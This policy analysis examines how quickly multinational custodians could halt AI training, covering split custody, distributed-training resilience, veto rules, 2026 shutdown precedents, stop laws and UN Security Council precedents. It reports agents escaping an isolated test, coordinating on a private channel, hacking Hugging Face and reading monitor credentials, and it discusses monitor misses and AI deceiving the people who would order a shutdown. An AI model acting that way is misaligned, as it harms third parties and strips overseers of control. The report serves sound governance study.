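# How Fast Could Several Countries Together Halt AI Training in an Emergency?

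## What a multinational halt has to do and where the time goes

The most capable AI models are made in training runs, which are long computations that use very large numbers of specialised chips to turn data into a working model. At present, one company usually conducts each run, and the government of the country where its data centres are located could in principle seize both the chips and the model. Some proposals for international AI projects would guard against this through split custody, in which several countries each hold part of what the project needs. The parts may be computers, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the cryptographic keys that unlock those weights. A government or body that holds a part is called a custodian.

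Split custody makes seizure harder, but it may also make it harder to stop a training run. If a run becomes dangerous, someone has to order a halt, meaning a stop that may be temporary, and several custodians may have to make that decision jointly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand, and lists a suitable emergency response plan among the open research questions. Any such plan has to account for decision time, the time from the first warning sign until the computation stops.

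### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

Forethought, a research organisation, published the most concrete design for split custody in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a work-in-progress note released in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to set up and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

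The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would give up frontier training outside the project, which would contract the work to one or more AI companies. Half of the computing capacity would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree.

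A footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing for this. The method hides a secret, such as a decryption key, as the value at zero of a random polynomial, and gives each custodian one point on it. If six custodians are needed to recover the secret, the polynomial has degree five, so any six points determine it. Five custodians who pool their shares learn nothing, because their points are compatible with every possible value of the secret.

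Voting power would depend on investment. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including those outside the project that have agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought in would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The list of major decisions includes the choice of contractor, deployment, the release of weights and treaty amendments, but not halting a training run. It does include "enforcement" of the project's agreements, so a halt for breach of the treaty might qualify. Members could also adopt a safety policy by supermajority that set the conditions for a halt in advance. Otherwise a simple majority would decide, and the US could order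 or refuse a halt with its own votes.

Forethought wants the kill switches as protection against the US itself, in case it takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. In the newsletter footnotes, Forethought concedes that the US plausibly would not accept them and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty appended to the note has no clause on the switches, so it doesn't specify who may use one, on what grounds, or how long the training run would then stay halted. The author has also become more doubtful that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe, but the design is still the best-specified example of what custodians would have to stop.

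### What stops when one site stops

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a weight. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and update the weights. The main phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

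Developers can spread this work over several sites, and the way they divide it determines what happens when a government turns one site off. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest method, which is to divide the data. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and then all sites exchange results before updating the weights. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 this way across neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar scheme between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's example is a hypothetical 100-day run over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre, with an update about every five seconds. If every update needs results from all sites, the loss of one stalls the other 22 within seconds.

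The stall can be short because the remaining sites still have complete copies of the model. Operators can drop the missing site and continue training, and systems built for this can reconfigure themselves in tens of seconds. Training is easier to disrupt when the model is divided by layers, with each site computing a different part of the network. If a site drops out, no other site is running its part, and training cannot resume until another site loads that part from a saved copy.

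Newer methods remove even the stall. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the chips into independent "learners", which train at their own pace and send updates to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of learners, which was one in most experiments. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing on average once a year, a system with eight learners never stopped training altogether and spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure was 58% for a conventional run that could shrink when chips failed and regrow when they returned. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real run of a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. That model is small by frontier standards, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that methods of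 this family work better as models grow.

Engineers built this resilience to cope with broken hardware, but the software would respond the same way if a government switched off a data centre. If the eight smaller founders in Forethought's design shared their half of the computing equally, the run would lose about 6% of its capacity when one left. Switching off the synchroniser would disrupt the run more, because the learners could no longer combine their work, but each would still have a full copy of the model and could keep training it alone.

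Withholding a key share for the divided weights does not stop a run in progress, because chips hold the weights in usable form while they train. The shares matter when someone wants to restart a stopped run from encrypted storage or copy the finished model elsewhere.

### Six steps between warning and stop

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery. A halt that several governments have to agree on needs a finer division of the period before the chips stop.

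| Step | What has to happen | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Instruments or staff pick up a warning sign | Models that behave differently under test; thefts that leave little trace |
| Notify | Project staff tell the custodians | Unclear contacts; reluctance to raise an alarm before being sure |
| Convene | Custodians assemble people with authority to act | Time zones, secure lines, absent ministers |
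| Judge the evidence | Custodians settle what the warning means | Secret or highly technical data; distrust of whoever supplies it |
| Decide | Members vote, or an authorised official gives the order | Consultation with capitals; a veto |
| Carry out | Operators stop the chips at every site | A host that refuses; a run that continues without the lost sites |

Suppose, with invented figures, that detection takes 12 hours, notification 2, convening 10, judging the evidence 40, the vote 6 and the shutdown 2, for a total decision time of 72 hours. An instant vote would cut the total to 66 hours, while halving the time for judging the evidence would cut it to 52 without changing the voting rule.

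Changing the order of the steps saves more time than speeding up any one of them. Under pre-delegated authority, an official is empowered in advance to stop the run without a fresh vote of the members, and the custodians convene, judge and vote afterwards. In the same example, the halt would then take the 16 hours needed to detect, notify and carry out, plus the time the official takes to decide. An automatic tripwire, which stops the run without a human decision when a measurement crosses a set threshold, would also remove the notification step. Neither helps with a danger that nobody has detected, and a tripwire responds only to what its designers chose to measure.

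It is easy to underestimate how long notification and convening take. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, considers a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system. It argues that reaching the right people and persuading them to shut the system down could take hours, days or longer. The case is hypothetical and the estimate isn't based on measured times, but a project with nine custodians would have more people to reach.

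### Three tempos of emergency

Whether 16 hours or 72 is fast enough depends on the emergency. The shortest emergencies last minutes to hours and involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, acting in ways nobody authorised. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, for instance when many agents interact too quickly for any overseer to follow. For accidents of this kind, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up in advance and quick to reset. For a system that deliberately works against its overseers, he recommends escalating measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting containment early restores the original danger. A halt that expires automatically after a day therefore suits an accident much better than a system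 that resists control. An order that covers only training also might not stop the agents, because earlier versions of the model may be running on other machines.

Theft and seizure move more slowly, over days. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for prepared response plans for stolen weights, power grabs from within the project, and the discovery of unacceptable risks. A halt after a theft cannot recover the stolen weights, but it keeps the thief from also taking a more capable version while staff close the breach. Seizure by a host government is harder to deal with because that government is a custodian. It would receive the notification, attend the meeting and vote while its engineers could be disconnecting the switches, and the other custodians would have only until the engineers finished to act.

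The slowest emergency plays out over weeks to months, as AI systems speed up AI research beyond what overseers can follow. Forethought gives the example of how algorithmic efficiency might improve by five orders of magnitude within a year. At a steady rate, that is a factor of about 2.6 every month, or about 18 over a three-month negotiation. A vote that takes a week would be tolerable. It is harder to judge the evidence, since the warning is a trend with no single alarming event, and to hold the halt long enough to be useful. Forethought would count pauses of just a few months as a large gain.

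Ordinary politics is slower than that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the US Congress can take several years to act, while AI went in four years from struggling with single lines of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. He proposes giving governments the power to block the deployment of models that fail safety tests. That power would take effect late in this kind of emergency, because a model can speed up research inside the project before anyone asks to release it.

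### False halts and missed halts

A false halt stops a training run when there is no emergency, and a missed halt is a failure to stop a run during one. Bengio and colleagues call this tension in AI policy generally an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

How sure custodians should be before they stop a run depends on how much harm a false halt or a missed one would do. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *C* the harm from a false halt and *L* the harm from a missed one. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a missed halt would do 99 times as much harm as a false one, stopping is better whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 1%.

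The rule favours halts that are cheap to undo. The server racks in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would cost about $150 billion. If they last five years, each idle day wastes roughly $80 million of hardware. That is a small loss compared with a catastrophe, and the run can resume from its last saved copy. If the chips were destroyed, as the milder variant of Forethought's proposal would allow, a false alarm would cost billions. A custodian with only that option would probably hesitate, which makes missed halts more likely.

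Frequent halts cause problems even when each one does little harm. An alarm that goes off wrongly on 1% of days would stop a 100-day run about once on average, and after a few such stops the custodians may start to take the alarm less seriously. Members who suspect that a rival outside the project is catching up will be even less patient.

### The veto over stopping and the veto over continuing

One party can obstruct a shared project with a veto over stopping, which lets it block a halt, or a veto over continuing, which lets it keep the run halted. Either is a standing veto if the party can use it at any time and without limit.

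In Forethought's design, the US can veto any halt that needs a vote, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. Kill switches would remove that veto if any one leader were allowed to act alone and the switches reached every site. But a leader could also stop the run again each time it restarted, so each of the nine founders would hold a veto over continuing and could use it to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Chip licences that lapse unless every custodian renews them would give each custodian the same veto.

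In theory, requiring several custodians to agree avoids both vetoes. Suppose each of the nine would recognise a real emergency with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A unanimity rule would then produce a halt only 39% of the time, and a six-of-nine rule 99% of the time. If any one custodian could stop the run, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly doing so during the run, the chance of at least one false halt would be about 9%; under a six-of-nine rule it would be negligible. Real custodians would not be independent, though, because they would rely on the same data from the same project, and allies tend to vote together. Assembling six governments also takes time, and in an emergency that lasts hours, a custodian who can delay the vote by a day can effectively veto the halt.

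The way a training run is divided among data centres can give their hosts a veto that the treaty does not. If the run is divided by layers and nobody else can load the missing piece, any host of a data centre can keep the run stopped, whatever the voting rule. If the data centres run independent learners, whoever hosts the most chips has the advantage. If each founder controlled only its own hardware, the eight founders other than the United States could all switch off and training would continue on the American half of the hardware at roughly half the speed.

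## How AI systems were stopped in 2026, and under what powers

In the summer of 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw two newly released models. A few weeks later its competitor OpenAI shut down a group of its AI agents after they broke into another company's servers. Neither the government nor OpenAI needed permission from anyone abroad, so their response times are a baseline for a halt that several custodians must agree on.

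### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to run the agents in an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out, and some attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a channel they had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack.

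The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders link it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
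| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which it has detected and stopped without knowing the source |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises a further alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
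| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym entirely |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model behind most of the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family, which it had missed |

OpenAI's decision time, measured to the first stopped test, depends on which warning counts as the first. It was 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert of 19 July, 22 days from the alert of 27 June, and nearly eight weeks from the observations in late May.

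The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of these. The tool detected the activity, and the right people were notified and traced it to the right test, but they judged that it could continue. The team that had watched the agents in May might have changed that judgment, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message channel in early July. OpenAI accepts in its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

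Two organisations had to share information to trace the attack. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. Until then, each company had seen only its own part of the incident. Custodians of a shared project could easily face the same problem, with the warning sign in one country and the damage in another.

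The delay also gave the agents time to read 956 stored secrets between the alert at 12:03 on 19 July and 17:37, when the first test was stopped. The secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

The shutdown of training on 25 July is probably the closest so far to an emergency halt of a training run. It came six days after the last alert, even though OpenAI ran its own research systems and needed nobody else's approval. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay, and some of it may have come from dealing first with the tests, which were the immediate danger. But the version found on 29 July suggests that even a single company can lose track of where its models are running.

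OpenAI also held back other training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for good results, on models meant for release. It was also keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI did this because of the incident and, separately, because of the hacking abilities it expected of its next model, Astra. A leading developer can therefore delay frontier training for weeks when it wants to, at what OpenAI calls significant cost. But postponing a run that hasn't started is much easier than interrupting one, and OpenAI could lift the hold whenever it liked.

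### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Automated monitors read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

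If both targets are met, a severe alert leads to a pause within about an hour of the flag. The more important change is that when staff are unsure, the new rule requires them to stop the test unless somebody can show that there is no need. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Pausing a test for a few hours does very little harm compared with breaking into another company.

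This is pre-delegated authority inside one company. OpenAI is also building systems that would end a test if the people paged do not answer quickly. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would be an automatic tripwire. These were still plans in August 2026.

How well the rule works depends on the monitors. OpenAI reports that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this type of behaviour, so a new type would be a harder test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives less favourable figures for Anthropic's monitoring, from a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks designed to test them, the monitors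 missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

OpenAI requires such monitors for reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools, but they cannot cover pre-training. In that phase the model is learning to predict text and takes no actions, so there is no chain of thought to read. A tripwire for pre-training would have to measure something else, such as how saved copies of the model perform on tests.

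### The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, trace what followed to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who were stress-testing Fable 5 that week.

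Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that US officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The models were still up when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m.

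Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m. and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The order used export controls, which are normally used to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access for everyone.

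A program run by the software developer Willison (2026) recorded almost exactly when the cut took effect. It sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its last answer shortly before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59 p.m. The binding order therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry out, and the cut came nearly nine hours after the call demanding a withdrawal within 90 minutes.

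The government's letter did not set out its evidence. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of it. The company complied with the order but, after looking at a report it believed to be the basis for it, argued that the flaws the method uncovered were minor and that other public models could find them too. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a different complaint from administration officials, who claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

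Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. A presidential order on AI signed a week earlier doesn't specify who may order a halt, and it expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement for new models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government was able to act on the day because it used an existing power that required no public justification.

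Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the reported method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The order took hours to carry out and nearly three weeks to undo. It had no expiry date, and there was no published standard that Anthropic had to meet.

The directive stopped access to finished models but didn't restrict training, so Anthropic could have kept a training run going throughout. Anthropic could act quickly because every customer reached the models through services that it or its partners operated, and refusing requests is simpler than halting a computation spread over several countries. The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government requested in the same month, is an even weaker precedent. OpenAI held back the release under protest, and Perez finds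 that the request rested on voluntary agreements.

For a shared project, the power used to halt it matters as much as the speed of the halt. If the US barred foreign nationals from a model built jointly by Forethought's nine founders, it would shut out the other eight while its own citizens kept access. After the events of June 2026, a custodian may suspect that any American halt is a seizure.

### Where the hours went

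Set against the six steps of decision time, the two halts look like this.

| Step | OpenAI, July | US directive, June |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 11½ days from the agents' return to the internet | At most three days from the public release |
| Notify | Immediate, by automated alert | Talks on the morning of 12 June, call at 1 p.m. |
| Convene | Not recorded | Not public |
| Judge the evidence | Within the 5 h 34 min between alert and first stop | Not public; Anthropic got no details in writing |
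| Decide | By 17:37 on 19 July | Written order 4 h 21 min after the call |
| Carry out | New tests blocked by the next day; training stopped after six days | 4 h 38 min |

The worked example in the previous section allowed 12 hours for detection and two for the shutdown, and both now look optimistic. OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for more than eleven days before the alert that led to the stop, and Anthropic needed over four hours to switch off two models that it controlled. It isn't clear how much of that time went to technical work and how much to lawyers reading the order.

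We can learn little from either case about how long it takes to convene decision-makers, because a company's on-call staff are already on duty and a single government can decide in private. Custodians in nine countries would need additional time to convene, and would then have to judge the evidence. In June, one government would not put such evidence even in a letter to the company it was ordering to act.

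### What national law allows

Neither halt relied on a law made for stopping AI. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, looked for such laws in forty instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. A binding stop requirement could be a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or an obligation to build the ability to halt into the system. Only seven of the forty contain any of these: the EU's AI Act, a California transparency law, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

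None of the seven targets training. Three apply to an AI system in operation, and the rest apply mainly to a service or its use. Perez found promises to delay development only in documents without legal force, such as AI companies' own frameworks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has no stop provision.

South Korea has perhaps the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in practice, because the power is spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated institution to support it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. Developers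 must suspend or repair a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also demand a suspension.

This leaves six of the nine founders in Forethought's design without a suitable law. The US has no federal statute on stopping AI. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and Japan's contains no power to order a halt. South Korea has the power just described, and Germany and the Netherlands come under the EU's AI Act, which doesn't allow any public authority to press its stop button. If the custodians voted for a halt tomorrow, several of them might have no clear legal means of enforcing it at data centres on their own soil.

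Perez also studied how harmful AI systems have been stopped in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems in use. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed beforehand. Excluding the cases in which AI was only incidental left 1,213 incidents.

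In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

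The "kill switch" in the narrow sense is the rarest of the five. Stops usually came from an institution with both the authority and the opportunity to act. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it had begun producing racist posts. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two crashes.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping the system existed but nobody used it, and that in the other 632 a stop was possible but nobody had created the means. In 506 of those 632, legal authority was missing. An example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its flaws were well documented, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

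That result suggests that better laws are most of the answer, but less strongly for agentic systems, the cases closest to a runaway AI project. For these systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. This evidence is thin, because most of the 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents. Agentic systems were also stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents against 18%, though Perez warns that the autonomy labels are among the least reliable in the data.

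The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. The coding convention counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. A stop that quietly prevents harm is also less likely to make the news and enter the database. The main limitation for planning a halt is that the incidents involve systems already in use, and the coding questions did not cover how long a stop took.

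### The AI Kill Switch Act and the British refusal

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would allow federal officials to make companies disable models that the officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. It is pending in the House of Representatives.

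Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would give the order, what it would cover and what would justify it. The June directive, an unpublished letter, left the same questions open, and a statute that answered them would be an improvement.

If the bill became law and the treaty behind Forethought's project did not limit it, the US government could stop the American half of the project's computing without calling a vote. Because the act would be a US statute, the other founders could not use it to stop a run that the US wanted to continue.

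The UK government has refused to adopt a kill switch. The UK has no AI statute, so a minister who wanted to stop a training run would have to find the power in an older law, as the US did with export controls. Searching for it during an emergency would delay the decision, and a company that doubted the minister's authority might wait for a court to confirm it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checkpoints as models become more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle who may stop a system that is already running.

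### Cutting the power

If nobody can make the operator stop a system, the obvious fallback is to turn off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do that quickly and lawfully.

Colgan and colleagues, writing for a research group at Brown University, describe six escalating steps, the last of which is cutting the power. The first is monitoring. The second is voluntary disconnection from networks, together with cancelling the system's passwords and other credentials. In the third, the developer shuts down the model. In the fourth, the operator shuts down the whole data centre, and the fifth is a compulsory disconnection from the internet. Each step has its own weakness. For example, a developer's shutdown fails if copies are already running on machines it doesn't control, and an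 internet disconnection fails if the authorities miss a single connection.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity is slow, partly because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The law is a bigger obstacle. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US power grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, but a capable agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a judge signs it.

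Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. They set aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials would probably ignore the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending its owner false logs. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted version, so nobody on the upper rungs can stop it.

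A training run is easier to find than a rogue agent. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an agent could hide in smaller and more numerous places than the sites that could have trained it. Custodians of a shared project would know where their data centres are, and they could write the authority to shut them down into the project's contracts from the start. They could then stop training at the fourth rung without involving a power company or a judge, provided the host government did not obstruct them.

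The upper rungs can also fail if decision-makers don't agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause this failure deliberately, by deceiving or persuading the people who would order the shutdown. This is easier when governments must decide jointly. If a halt needs six votes out of nine, a system could block it by leaving only four governments in doubt.

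## The UN Security Council: same-day decisions and vetoes

Governments already make emergency decisions together in the UN Security Council. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected for two-year terms. States that join the UN agree to be bound by the Council's decisions, and according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook*, they also gave it global authority over the use of force. The Council has worked under time pressure since 1946, and its record shows how fast governments can act together when some of them hold a veto.

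### Calling a meeting and passing a resolution

Every member keeps a representative at UN headquarters in New York at all times, so the Council can meet within hours. Under *Chapter I* of the Council's rules, the president, a post that rotates monthly, can call a meeting at any time and must call one whenever a member asks.

A resolution is harder to pass. It needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. It can still pass if a permanent member abstains or stays away. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, also need nine votes, but nobody can veto them.

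The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting mainly when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. The duty doesn't extend to binding measures such as sanctions, so a permanent member accused of starting a war can veto an order to stop it. Several states recently drafted a General Assembly resolution encouraging members to respect even this limited duty, but they did not submit it during the Assembly's 2025–26 session (Gaston, 2026, *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*).

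### Korea, Kuwait and September 2001

North Korea invaded the South before dawn on 25 June 1950, which was the afternoon of 24 June in New York. At about 3 a.m. New York time on 25 June, the US asked for a Security Council meeting. The Council met at 2 p.m. and by evening had adopted Resolution 82, which called on the North to withdraw, a little over a day after the invasion. The Council could judge the evidence quickly because a UN commission was already in Korea and could send its own report. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution, but it had been boycotting the Council since January over who should hold China's seat.

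Two days later Resolution 83 recommended that members give South Korea military help. It got seven votes, the minimum needed on the Council, which then had eleven members. President Truman had announced American air and naval support earlier that day, so the vote gave international backing to a decision the United States had made alone.

The Council acted even faster when Iraq invaded Kuwait in the early hours of 2 August 1990. About eleven hours later, the Council adopted Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw. The vote was 14–0, with Yemen not taking part. The Soviet Union, long a major arms supplier to Iraq, voted with the US.

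Resolution 660 had no means of enforcement, and Iraq ignored it. Resolution 661 imposed a trade embargo on 6 August, and on 25 August the Council allowed navies to enforce it. On 29 November, 119 days after the invasion, Resolution 678 authorised "all necessary means" to free Kuwait if Iraq did not leave by 15 January.

The four days to the embargo are the closer parallel to a training halt. An embargo requires governments to make companies on their territory stop doing something, as would an international order to halt training. The 119 days are a poor guide to how long a halt would take, because the US and its allies needed much of that time to move an army to the Gulf.

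On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence but did not require governments to do anything specific. The Council imposed binding duties on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks, when Resolution 1373 obliged every state to freeze terrorists' assets. It took this long even though the victim was a permanent member and the other four did not oppose action.

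### Rwanda: slow without a veto

In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters about hidden weapons and preparations to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Officials there told him not to raid the weapons stores and did not pass the cable to the Council. The genocide began nearly three months later, after the president's plane was shot down on 6 April.

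The Council's first resolution on the killings, on 21 April, cut the peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. The Council did not vote to expand the force to 5,500 and impose an arms embargo until 17 May, and only about 550 troops were in place by late July. Hundreds of thousands of people were already dead when it authorised a separate French-led operation on 22 June.

No permanent member cast a veto. The US was wary after losing soldiers in Somalia, and few governments were willing to send troops. Removing the veto would therefore not have made the Council much faster.

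Rwanda's government also held one of the elected seats that year. Its representative took part in the meetings while its forces were carrying out the genocide, and voted against the arms embargo. A custodian that was seizing a shared AI project would likewise take part in the meetings about the seizure and have a vote on the response.

### Ukraine and the way round a veto

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while holding the Council's presidency. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution that would have required it to stop using force immediately. Eleven members had voted in favour.

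The other members then used Uniting for Peace, a procedure the General Assembly created in 1950 in case a divided Council could not act. When a veto, or the threat of one, blocks the Council, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of UN members. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) explains that the Council's request counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

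*Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (Global Issues, 2022) reports that Russia cast its veto on a Friday, the Council called the session on Sunday by 11 votes to one, and the Assembly was due to meet on Monday. On Wednesday 2 March, the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to five that Russia withdraw. The session opened within 24 hours of the request, but the resolution came five days after the veto.

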